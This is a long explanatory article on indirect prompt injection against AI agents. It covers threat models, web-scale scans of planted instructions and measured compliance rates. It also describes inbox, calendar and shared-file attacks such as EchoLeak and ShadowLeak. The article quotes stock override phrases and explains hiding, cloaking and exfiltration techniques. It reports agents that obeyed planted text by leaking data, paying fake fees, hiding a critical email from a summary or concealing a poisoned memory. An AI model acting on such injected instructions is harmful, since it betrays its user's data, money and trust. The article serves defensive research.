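# Untargeted and Targeted Third-Party Attackers of AI Agents: How to Model the Threat

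## What is a third-party attacker of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out a task for a user. The tools may let it open web pages, read and send email, run code or make payments, and the agent decides which to use and in what order. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of its progress over many steps and that its actions change things outside the conversation. For example, a chatbot asked about hotels gives advice, while an agent may book a room and charge a credit card.

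A third-party attacker takes advantage of the fact that an AI agent has to read a great deal of text by strangers to do its work. The attacker is neither the agent's user nor its operator, and reaches it only through content it reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The attacker writes an instruction for the agent into that content, which security researchers call prompt injection. Many of them call it "indirect prompt injection" to distinguish it from hostile text that a user types in directly. It also differs from a jailbreak, in which users try to make a model break its own rules.

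### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, divides that sequence into three parts, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt, s, is where the company running the agent sets its rules, u is the user's message, and d is everything the agent has fetched, such as web pages and tool outputs. The model should follow s and u and treat d as material to work on, but any token in any part can influence its next action. Designers want this to some extent, since a useful agent must be able to act on what it reads, such as a price.

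An attacker who controls a piece of d looks for the text x most likely to produce an unwanted result. This is the x that maximises Pr[J(R, O) = true], where R is the model's response once x is in the sequence, O is the attacker's objective, and J is a judge that decides whether R achieves O. If x is 50 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 candidates, so no developer can try them all in advance.

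*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software around the model puts trusted and untrusted text in separate messages, then joins them into one string, with special markers showing where each message begins and what type it is. A well-written library stops attackers from inserting genuine markers through outside text. But they can still write something that resembles a marker, and the model may treat it as real because it has only learned from examples to respect the markers.

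Vendors also publish rankings of whose instructions should take priority. As Damianakis and Psounis summarize them, the model trainer's hard rules come first, followed by the provider's system prompt, the developer's instructions and the user's messages. Web pages, tool outputs, uploaded files and text that a user merely quotes have no authority. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that no reliable mechanism exists to enforce these boundaries within one token sequence. Pillar Security is a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, but academic researchers describe the same weakness.

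Separating data from instructions more cleanly would not fully solve the problem, because some instructions in fetched text deserve attention. For example, a hotel page may tell guests to phone ahead if they will arrive after midnight, and a good assistant should heed that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that defences based on this separation miss attacks that misrepresent the context, and also interfere with behaviour that is appropriate in context.

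As of late 2026, nobody has found a complete fix, and Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement among researchers that the problem is "not solvable, only containable". Containment has improved a good deal. Chen and colleagues trained a model that attackers hijacked on 8.8% of tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, when given 800 attempts at each task. The best-defended earlier model was hijacked on 78.8%.

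### The 2023 paper that named the problem

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the person typing was the attacker. For example, users of applications built on GPT-3 found wordings that made the application drop its task or reveal its hidden instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the hostile text comes from someone else. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and compared a model processing untrusted text to a computer running untrusted code.

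The researchers tested the idea on mock applications of their own and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar that read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in page code that the browser does not display, and the assistant followed them. In one session, the hidden text told the assistant to extract the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not script the conversation. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. The assistant answered, asked about plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had the name, it offered a link with the name encoded in it, which would send the name to the attacker if the user clicked.

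These demonstrations on a handful of systems show that the attack can work, but not how often it does. Instructions hidden in a software package could also influence GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes programmers' code, but this result was weaker, and the effect shrank considerably inside larger applications.

### Five steps from planting to gain

For an attack of this kind to succeed, the attacker must plant an instruction, an agent must read it, comply with it and have the privilege to carry it out, and the attacker must gain something. Privilege here means what an agent can read, change, send or spend.

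Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels in Lisbon and book the best one. The agent opens a travel site and reads the descriptions, prices and about a hundred reviews. One review begins with ordinary remarks about the breakfast, then tells any AI assistant reading the page that the comparison is already finished and instructs it to book a particular hotel through a link in the review.

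The reviewer planted the instructions in a few minutes and needed only the ability to post. Companies sometimes restrict their agents to a list of approved sites, but *IPI-proxy* (2026), which describes a tool for testing web-browsing agents, points out that anyone who can comment on an approved site can still plant instructions there. Comments are an uncommon route so far. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traced under 2% of the planted instructions in its main web sample to comments and similar user posts, and most of the rest to the sites' own operators.

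The agent then has to read the review. It may never open that page, or it may load only the ten newest reviews. Greshake and colleagues call this passive delivery, because the attacker leaves the text somewhere for an agent to retrieve. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text, for instance by emailing someone whose assistant processes incoming mail. In both cases, people may not notice the text, since an attacker can hide it from them while keeping it readable to the software.

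An agent may follow an injected instruction on some attempts and not on others, so researchers measure its compliance rate, the share of attempts in which it follows the instruction. An agent can also comply without any outward sign. One scenario in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public attack competition, used a fake marketing email with hidden text that told the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A user who relied on the summary would have had no reason to look further.

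The harm an agent can do by obeying an attacker depends on what it is allowed to do. If the hotel agent can only write summaries, the worst outcome is a slanted recommendation. If it holds a payment card, the user may pay for a room they would not have chosen, or for one that does not exist. If it can also read the user's mailbox, it might forward the contents to a stranger. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business AWS and the SANS Institute, a training body. They place most of the risk in agents that combine sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. AWS sells security services, but the same rule of thumb is common among practitioners with nothing to sell.

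Finally, the attacker has to gain something from the attack. A reviewer who owns the recommended hotel profits from the booking itself. A reviewer who has collected card numbers must still turn them into money before the bank cancels the cards, a step security researchers call monetisation. Some attackers don't want money and are satisfied with causing a nuisance.

For a single planted instruction and a single agent, the chance of success is a product:

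P(success) = P(read) × P(comply | read) × P(privilege | comply) × P(gain | act)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance that the agent complies once it has read the text. A travel site that removes suspicious reviews lowers P(read), and a rule that the user must confirm every payment lowers P(privilege | comply). If any term is zero, the attack fails.

### The third party among the other actors

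Several people and organisations are involved in the hotel search, and they should have different levels of authority over the agent. The ranking below follows Damianakis and Psounis, and Chu gives a similar one.

| Actor | In the hotel example | How its words reach the model | Authority its instructions should carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Training and fixed rules | Highest |
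| Deployer | The travel company offering the assistant | System prompt, choice of tools | High |
| User | The person who wants a room | Messages | Medium |
| Site owner | The site that hosts the reviews | Page content | None |
| Third-party attacker | The reviewer | Text inside the page content | None |

Chu finds that most agents in practice place high trust in what the environment returns, although it ranks last, and calls this error "principal trust inversion". The reviewer depends on this error and does not need to be present when the agent makes it. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), the attacker influences the agent through content that the agent encounters for an otherwise legitimate reason.

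The site owner may or may not be an attacker. A travel site that unknowingly hosts the review is just a carrier, and it can help somewhat by moderating what people post. A site that writes instructions for agents into its own pages is itself a third party and may be an attacker, although many owners do this only to keep automated scrapers away from their content.

The term "third-party attacker" fits people who supply content better than people who supply components. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) distinguishes attackers who control outside content from attackers who build components for the agent, such as plugins and tools. Someone has to choose to install a component, which gives the user or the deployer a chance to inspect it, whereas nobody makes a comparable choice about one review among a hundred.

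A malicious user deliberately asks the system to help cause harm, and has an account that the deployer can monitor or close. The user in the hotel example has done nothing wrong and bears the loss. This person is a victim user, someone whose own agent an attacker turns against them or against people who trust them.

### From everyone's agent to one person's inbox

In an untargeted attack, the attacker plants instructions where any agent may read them, without choosing a particular victim. Google searched an archive of the public web for such text, and describes attackers who plant it on websites, hoping to corrupt any AI system that browses them. In a targeted attack, the attacker tailors the instructions to a chosen person or organisation and delivers them to that target. An example would be an email to a company's finance director that mentions a real supplier and a real invoice.

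Many attacks fall between untargeted and targeted. An instruction posted on a public forum that only tax accountants use will mostly reach agents that work for them, and the attacker can guess what those agents handle. Greshake and colleagues suggest that a government trying to identify journalists or whistle-blowers could place its text where such people are likely to go. They class attacks on people who search for a certain topic as targeted, but it seems more accurate to put these in the middle, since the attacker has picked a group without knowing whose agent will turn up. The hotel review is near the untargeted end, although only agents looking for a room in Lisbon are likely to come across it.

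An attack's position on the spectrum from untargeted to targeted depends on how narrow the set of intended victims is and how closely the attacker has tailored the text to them. Where the text appears can be misleading. Chen and colleagues cite an incident in which an attacker opened an issue, a kind of public bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub. A coding agent read the specially written title and ran the attacker's code. Anyone could have seen that page, but the agents most likely to process it were those working on that one project. Conversely, an attacker who emails the same text to a million addresses delivers it actively but targets no one in particular.

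### Threat models and safety cases

A threat model describes who may attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Chu classifies attackers by their position relative to the system, their knowledge of it, their goal, and whether they attack once or run a sustained campaign. Under this scheme, the hotel reviewer is an external attacker who knows only the agent's observable behaviour, wants to change it, and attacks once.

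Published threat models differ most in how much they assume the attacker knows. Damianakis and Psounis assume that the attacker knows what sort of system they face, such as a chatbot or an agent, but not the exact text of its system prompt. Chen and colleagues let the attacker know the user's request and the surrounding data, and acknowledge that this favours the attacker. The public competition's organisers also call their set-up more permissive than typical real conditions, where an attacker would need separate reconnaissance to learn details such as the names of the agent's tools. A success rate measured under such permissive assumptions probably overstates what an anonymous reviewer would achieve, and is a better guide to what an attacker who has studied one victim would achieve.

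A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The threat model determines which attackers the safety case must cover, and therefore the conditions under which its evidence counts. If the deployer of the hotel assistant argues that it screens new accounts and bans abusive ones, the argument may be sound for malicious users, but it does not cover the reviewer, who never opened an account.

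The threat model also has to specify which kinds of attack the tests must include, because a large number of tests can repeat the same few attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained two copies of a small model, one on 7,132 successful attacks from an automated tool and the other on 4,282 from a second tool. They then tested both copies with attacks that were not in the training data. In the worst case, these attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger set and on 11 against the other. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked tasks that simple attacks could already break, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. They attributed the gap at least partly to the tools repeatedly rewording a few successful tricks. If a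 deployer reports only the number of attacks an agent has withstood, readers therefore can't tell how many different attacks were tested.

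## What instructions are being planted on the open web, and do they work?

Several research teams have searched the public web for instructions aimed at AI agents. They found thousands on a tiny share of websites, and most were clumsy. In the largest test, AI models rarely obeyed them. But the searches cover only part of what agents read, and the models in that test were summarising pages, not acting on them.

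### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most thorough count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that collects billions of pages a month. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a named site, such as a shop or a blog, and can hold thousands of pages.

Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered by keyword. They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from published attacks and earlier research, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to produce a list of 3,963 phrases. The filter picked out 27,860 passages, many of them harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped the matches by wording and surroundings, labelled the groups,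 and read the remaining passages individually. They kept only passages that functioned as instructions to a machine.

The researchers made an exception for HTTP headers, which a web server sends before a page and browsers do not display. They accepted every match there because phrases like these have no normal use in a header.

This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, and confirmed another 3,312 instructions, bringing the total to 15,387 on 2,042 hosts. The additions help describe what people plant but not how common it is, because the researchers asked those services only for pages that matched.

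In the Common Crawl sample, site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions, and another 17.6% came from people whose content the site hosts, such as employers posting job adverts. Comments, reviews and similar posts supplied the remaining 1.8% but appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts (28%). They supply few instructions per site because a commenter usually reaches one page at a time, while an operator can add an instruction to every page with one change to the server's settings.

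Many of the instructions are nearly identical. When Khodayari and colleagues grouped those that differed by only a few words, 54 templates covered 95% of the collection. The most common template, found on 373 hosts, tells the agent to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Some templates are common only because one or two sites repeat them. A demand for a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

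Other templates did spread widely. One that tells the agent to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely appeared on 1,018 hosts, about once on each, and 1,017 hosts sent a header named X-LLM. These are probably the same servers, run by one operator or set up from one copied configuration. If so, half of the hosts in the collection may come from one source, and the number of people planting instructions is much smaller than the number of hosts.

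### Hidden text and how long it stays

About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments in the page's code, and the structured data that sites publish for search engines. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened those pages in a browser in January 2026, only 236 of these instructions (5.1%) were visible to a person, and 2,703 were hidden. Another 1,583 had disappeared, and the rest were on pages that would not load. The most common ways to hide text were giving it nearly the same colour as the background, covering it with another element, and placing it outside the visible part of the window.

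The researchers define "hidden" broadly, including any text whose contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. A pale grey footer may therefore qualify even though a patient reader could make it out. This may partly explain why Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, got a different result. Plain visible text was the most common method in its data, at 37.8%, and its examples include instructions in page footers that visitors seldom read.

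To find out how long planted instructions last, Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Share of those copies with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

So about two thirds of the pages with an archived copy had carried an instruction for at least a year. But this count includes only pages that still had one in October 2025, so it misses instructions that had already been removed. About a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements that were present in October 2025 had gone by January 2026, often because a job listing had closed or a form had changed. The long-lived ones are probably mostly site-wide settings that an operator switched on and forgot.

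### Do models follow them?

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions work. They drew 100 different ones at random, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise each page. Each model received every page in four formats:

- plain text, with all the page code stripped out
- the page's HTML code
- the raw response, which includes the HTTP headers
- a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it

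This came to 5,200 runs, and the researchers manually read every answer. Model size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model.

| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 14.2% | 20.7% |
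| Large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed (size not public) | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Overall, the models followed the instruction in 81 runs (1.6%). The format of the page mattered more than the size of the model. Compliance was 3.9% on plain text, 1.1% on both HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% on raw responses. Small models reached 8% on plain text. The researchers attribute the effect of format to clues in the page code that a passage is hidden or out of place. Without the code, the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

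The low rates on HTML and raw responses are partly due to failed runs. Those formats were too long for some models, and about 20% of HTML runs and 26% of raw-response runs ended in an error. A model that produces no usable summary cannot follow an instruction. Also, as the study describes the formats, only the raw response includes headers. If any of the 100 instructions came from a header, the model never saw it in the other three formats, yet those runs still count as resistance. The measured rates therefore combine the chance that a model reads an instruction with the chance that it then complies.

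The 0.6% for closed models also needs care. It covers only two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a small model from ByteDance, which followed the instruction five times in total and almost never on anything but plain text. Five out of 200 plain-text runs is 2.5%, which is a better estimate for an assistant that strips pages down to text before its model reads them.

In six runs, a model said that the page contained a malicious instruction and followed it anyway. In one kind of case, it switched its answer to German, as the page demanded. A deployer who counts warnings as successful defences would misclassify these runs.

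### Summarising a page is not the same as acting on it

A summarisation test gives the model one page, asks for one answer and provides no tools, so the model can fail only by writing the wrong thing. If the planted text tells it to delete files or send money, the test can't show whether it would have tried. An agent reads many pages over many steps, and something it accepts early can affect what it does later. But the agent's deployer can add rules that the test left out, such as asking the user before every payment. Khodayari and colleagues accept that other tasks could produce higher or lower rates.

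An instruction that looks like a normal step in the user's task is harder for a model to spot than "Ignore all previous instructions", which is suspicious because it has nothing to do with a task such as summarising a page.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security vendor Zscaler in July 2026, describes a live website that posed as documentation for a programming library. Hidden text on the site presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step. Zscaler's researchers built an agent that could browse and make payments, then sent it to the site with 26 different models, in a sealed environment with no real money and no spending limit. Four models paid, two of them Meta's Llama models and two Google's Gemini models.

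The 15% figure is not a compliance rate for agents, because Zscaler counted models rather than attempts and used one site that it had already identified as malicious. It also gave the agent complete freedom to spend, which a careful deployer would not do. Still, some models paid when the payment looked like part of the job, though they would probably have ignored a crude order to send money.

In its other test, Zscaler used a fake copy of a cryptocurrency service and asked the models which addresses to trust. No model was fooled when the real site was among the pages. GPT-5.4 judged the fake legitimate when it appeared with other pages but without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the fake was the only page. The same planted text can fail or succeed depending on what else the agent has read, which a single compliance rate doesn't show.

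The user's request can also make a difference. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a test by Signals Corps, a company that sells security for AI agents. The testers put instructions in a site's HTTP headers and had three Claude models do everyday tasks on the site using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. By default, the models noticed the headers but did not act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they followed the planted instructions in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs is very few, but the result makes sense because the user had given the site authority it would not otherwise have.

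All of these tests took place in laboratories. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes an attempt to catch real agents. For eleven days in April 2026, pages on its host site carried, in white text one pixel high, one of three instructions for any visiting agent to request a particular address and give its own name.

The experiment logged 59 requests, 11 of which were tests by the people running it. Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many agents read the pages.

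There is even less evidence of real victims. Unit 42 describes a page that tried to trick an automated advert checker into approving a scam, but knows of no confirmed case of this working on a checker in use. Zscaler found that the payment site's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so it suspects the money came from earlier scams.

### What the companies found

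Google ran a search similar to that of Khodayari and colleagues on several monthly editions of Common Crawl. Its researchers looked for popular phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each passage seemed out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. Detections they classed as malicious rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google did not publish the number of detections behind the 32% rise. If the number is small, a few new sites in the archive could account for the whole increase. Google's description of the detected instructions is more informative. Its researchers mostly found individual site owners running experiments or pranks, and saw little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

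The security vendors rely on telemetry, the records that their products and scanners send back, which helps find interesting cases but is a poor measure of how common they are. Unit 42 catalogued 22 techniques and described 12 cases in addition to the scam advert, whose page contained 24 injection attempts. It classed 14.2% of its detections as attempts to destroy data. The closest category in Khodayari and colleagues' collection, instructions containing destructive commands, makes up about 1%. The categories don't match exactly, but a gap this large probably reflects where each team looked, since a company that hunts for malicious sites will find a higher share of malicious instructions.

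Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports cases that the security vendor Forcepoint found by searching its telemetry for four phrases. Sewani argues that the same templates on several sites suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues, with a far larger collection, also found heavy reuse but no evidence of coordination. Copying seems the simpler explanation, because anyone can paste the public wording into a page. One of Sewani's ten cases is an instruction to write a poem about corn, which is of little use to a fraudster. It would also work poorly as a probe, because the person who planted it never sees the summary that the agent writes for someone else. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated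 campaigns.

The most recent scan, by Andrews, checked only the HTTP headers of 217 million web responses from September 2026, about a tenth of that month's Common Crawl. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, but most of these headers pointed to another resource, such as a guide for agents. Only 30 sites tried to give agents orders, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. Signals Corps also searched llms.txt files, which some sites publish as a guide for AI systems, and found injection attempts on 2 of 113,457 sites.

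These figures allow a rough check on whether planting has increased sharply. In the October 2025 data, site operators had placed instructions of any kind on 179 hosts, in a sample more than five times as large. The two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the number of sites in a sample does not grow in proportion to the number of pages. But the 30 sites in the smaller sample do not suggest a surge in headers over the year.

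### What the scans cannot see

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google left social media for a separate study, although people have already seen prompt injections there. Khodayari and colleagues point out that agents often do their most personal work, such as customer support, on the kind of platform that Common Crawl misses.

The keyword filters also affect what the scans find. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found tell the agent to abandon its current task. Their phrase list consists largely of ways to say that, so the figure partly reflects the list. They acknowledge that their scan would miss disguised wording, other languages, and instructions inside images. It would also miss text that contains no command. If the hotel review had merely claimed that the hotel now takes bookings only through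 a certain link, it would contain no suspicious phrase, and an agent might still follow the link.

Some pages assemble their instructions only after a browser opens them. Unit 42 found one whose script decoded hidden text after a delay, so a scanner reading only the original code would miss it.

A site can also show an instruction only to agents, a practice called cloaking. Software usually identifies itself when it requests a page, and the server can use that to decide what to send. ilSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, describes an experiment in which Signals Corps built such a server. It sent agents a header urging them to download and run a script. The page itself stayed the same, and people using a normal browser saw nothing unusual.

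Some websites already detect AI bots, which would let them show instructions only to those visitors. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server took the visitor for an AI bot, and 136 of them had labelled Common Crawl's crawler as one. Instructions hidden from people but shown to every AI bot might therefore still appear in Common Crawl's archive, but instructions shown only to one company's shopping agent would not. Nobody knows how many sites target a single agent this way, and searching the archive more thoroughly would not help. Researchers would have to visit sites while posing as the agents that attackers want to reach.

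### How much comfort to take from low numbers

An agent that reads 1,000 pages drawn at random from the archive has about a 0.8% chance (1,000 × 9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion) of encountering one of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. If a million agents each did this, about 8,000 would encounter one. At compliance rates between 0.6% and 4.2%, about 50 to 340 of them would follow it, and most of those would do nothing worse than spoil a summary.

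Agents don't choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions on the 10,000 most popular domains, which should make encounters rarer. But attackers can also make encounters more likely. The operators of both sites that Zscaler studied had filled them with search terms so that an agent looking for the library or the cryptocurrency service would be likely to find them. Such a page may be the first result an agent opens, even if it is only one in a billion in the archive.

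The low compliance rates also reflect how little effort most people put into the instructions they plant. A person who hides a joke on a blog does not test it against current models or rewrite it when it fails. Attackers who do make that effort succeed more often. Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of its browser agent, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's protections and 11.2% with them. Models have improved since then, but those attacks were designed to succeed, unlike most of the instructions the scans found.

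The scans suggest that, up to September 2026, an agent reading public, crawlable pages would seldom have met an instruction from a competent thief. They show no sign that mass planting had become a working criminal business. They do not show that agents would resist a competent thief, and they leave out email and shared documents, where an attacker can send text directly to one person and crawlers will not collect it.

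## How does an attack aimed at one person's inbox or documents work?

In an attack on one person's inbox, the victim's own assistant reads the attacker's message the next time the victim asks about their mail. To succeed, the attacker has to find a channel the assistant reads, learn what the assistant can do, write a message that fits the victim's work, wait for an ordinary request that leads the assistant to read it, and get the assistant to leak data or take an action. Researchers have shown several times that this can work, mostly on accounts they controlled. There is far less evidence of criminals succeeding against real victims.

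### Four published demonstrations

Aim Security found a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's account. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant, mainly through calendar invitations. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading the web and any accounts the user has connected, then writes a report. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs attacked Manus, an agent that can connect to Gmail. Aim, Radware and the company behind Salt Labs sell security products, as does SafeBreach, which employs one of the three Gemini researchers.

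| Attack | Product | What the attacker needed | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | To get one email to an employee who uses Copilot | Internal data went to the attacker's server | Aim reported it in January 2025; Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 |
| Calendar invitations | Google Gemini | The victim's email address, and a calendar that accepts the invitation | Deleted events, opened a window, filmed the user, among 14 scenarios | The researchers reported it in February 2025; Google said in June 2025 that it had added defences |
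| ShadowLeak | OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research | To get one email to a Gmail account connected to the agent | An employee's name and address went to the attacker's server | Radware reported it in June 2025; OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025 |
| Salt Labs' email attack | Manus | To get one email to a Gmail account connected to the agent | The sender's code ran in the agent's environment | Salt Labs reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme, and says the flaw no longer works |

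### Finding a channel the assistant reads

Suppose an attacker wants to reach a company's finance director. The attacker needs an address whose messages the director's AI assistant reads, and a work email address is often enough.

Nassi and colleagues needed only the victim's email address, because an emailed invitation can put an event in a Google calendar. Users can set their calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they reply. The researchers think most people keep the default, but they did not measure this. They point out that the stricter settings do little against a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who may be a known sender because of earlier messages.

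An attacker can also use shared files. Radware lists Google Drive, Dropbox, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams among the sources that Deep Research could read, and argues that the same attack would work through them, though it demonstrated the attack only through Gmail. To use a shared folder, the attacker needs permission to add a file, which a supplier may already have, or must persuade someone else to save one there.

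The attempt fails at this point if a spam filter stops the message or if no assistant reads the account. Reddy and Gujral assume that the message gets through, which is plausible for plain text with no malicious attachment. TechRadar quotes a 2026 Menlo report in which 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to calendars. If the email figure holds for the attacker's targets, roughly two in three messages would reach an inbox that no agent reads.

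### Learning which assistant the victim uses

The same text works better on some assistants than others, so the attacker wants to know which one the victim uses and what it has permission to do. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks published attacks into the stages of a malware infection, records no reconnaissance in the invitation attack. The researchers already knew the assistant because they had chosen the product, but a real attacker would have to find out or guess. If a job advert mentions that the company uses Microsoft 365, Copilot is a reasonable guess, but the finance director may not have it.

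Once the attacker knows which product the victim uses, they can practise on their own account. Radware's researchers asked Deep Research what tools it had, and read the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed to work out what it was doing at each stage. The attacker in Reddy and Gujral's threat model cannot query the victim's Copilot, but the model does not rule out the attacker buying their own subscription.

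An attacker's rehearsal does not reproduce the victim's set-up. The attack that opens a window through Gemini works only if the victim has connected a motorised window to Google's home controls, and the attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android phones. The vendor may also change the model or add a filter between the rehearsal and the attack, and the attacker would find out only when the attack failed.

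### Writing a message that fits the victim's work

The message has to look like ordinary business both to the victim, who may open it, and to the filters that screen what the assistant reads. Aim's researchers wrote theirs as normal business content, and Microsoft's prompt injection filter did not catch it. Radware's example posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring. It instructed the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and submit them to the attacker's page, which was disguised as a staff lookup.

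To write such a message, the attacker must know what the victim works on and what the inbox is likely to contain. Radware assumed the attacker knew both. In its scenario, the inbox held a recent message with an employee's details, and the user asked the agent to check every source that could have information about a new-employee process. A request that broad gives the agent much more reason to open a page mentioned in an email than a request to list unread messages does.

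Radware reports that Deep Research refused the first versions of the attack, which openly asked for the data. Later versions worked some of the time, and in some runs the agent contacted the attacker's server but left out the stolen details. The final version succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not say how many it ran. The researchers were acting as an adaptive attacker, one who studies the defence and changes the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Their 100% success rate does not show how well a first draft would work for an attacker who cannot see the result, as most attackers who email a stranger cannot.

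The invitations in the Gemini study contained nothing about the victim's life or work. Nassi and colleagues call their attacks targeted because the attacker picks the victim and the outcome in advance, but they add that sending the same invitation to more people takes almost no extra effort. Such an invitation therefore falls between a tailored email and a mass mailing.

### Waiting for an ordinary request

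Many assistants do nothing with a message until the user asks for something. In the Gemini study, a question about upcoming events was enough to bring the invitation into the assistant's context. *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that even then the attack is not guaranteed to activate.

For each question, Copilot searches for passages that seem relevant and adds those to the model's input, rather than the whole mailbox. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. An email about invoices may therefore not be retrieved when the finance director asks about travel. Timing can also matter. Radware's example request covered only that day's emails, so it would not have included a message sent the day before.

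Researchers often call these attacks "zero-click", which can wrongly suggest that the victim does nothing. In EchoLeak, the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question. Nassi and colleagues call their own attacks "1/2-click" because they depend on a request that people make many times a day.

Even when the assistant picks the right message, text that the attacker has hidden from the human reader may not reach the model. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), written for the security vendor Malwarebytes, explains that whether it does depends on how each tool extracts and prepares the email. Some tools may remove the hidden text even if nobody intended that as a defence.

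Assistants that keep notes about their users between sessions give an attacker more time. CybersecAsia's *Just a single malicious email can poison your AI agent's memory* reports on research from July 2026 in which one email caused a personal agent to store a false fact and conceal the change. The fact could then influence later answers and actions, so the attack doesn't depend on what the victim asks next.

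### Getting the data or the action out

The attacker then needs a way to receive the data, and Copilot could not send emails by itself. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot put sensitive details in the web address of an image in its answer. When the victim's app automatically tried to load the image, it sent the details to the attacker's server as part of the request. The victim saw at most what looked like a broken image.

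*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot attack that put the stolen data in a link, so it worked only if the victim clicked. Researchers found that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. By January 2025, Aim's researchers had an attack on the same product that needed no click.

The route by which stolen data leaves differs from product to product. Deep Research could open web addresses itself, and Radware found no comparable limit on which addresses it could visit. Willison reports in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that when a user of Superhuman AI, an email assistant, asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly.

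TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a way to steal data without sending it over the open internet. Check Point Research, part of a security vendor, found that the isolated environments ChatGPT sets up for different accounts could all reach one internal service. The victim's agent could leave Gmail data there, and the attacker could collect it from another account. OpenAI has closed that path.

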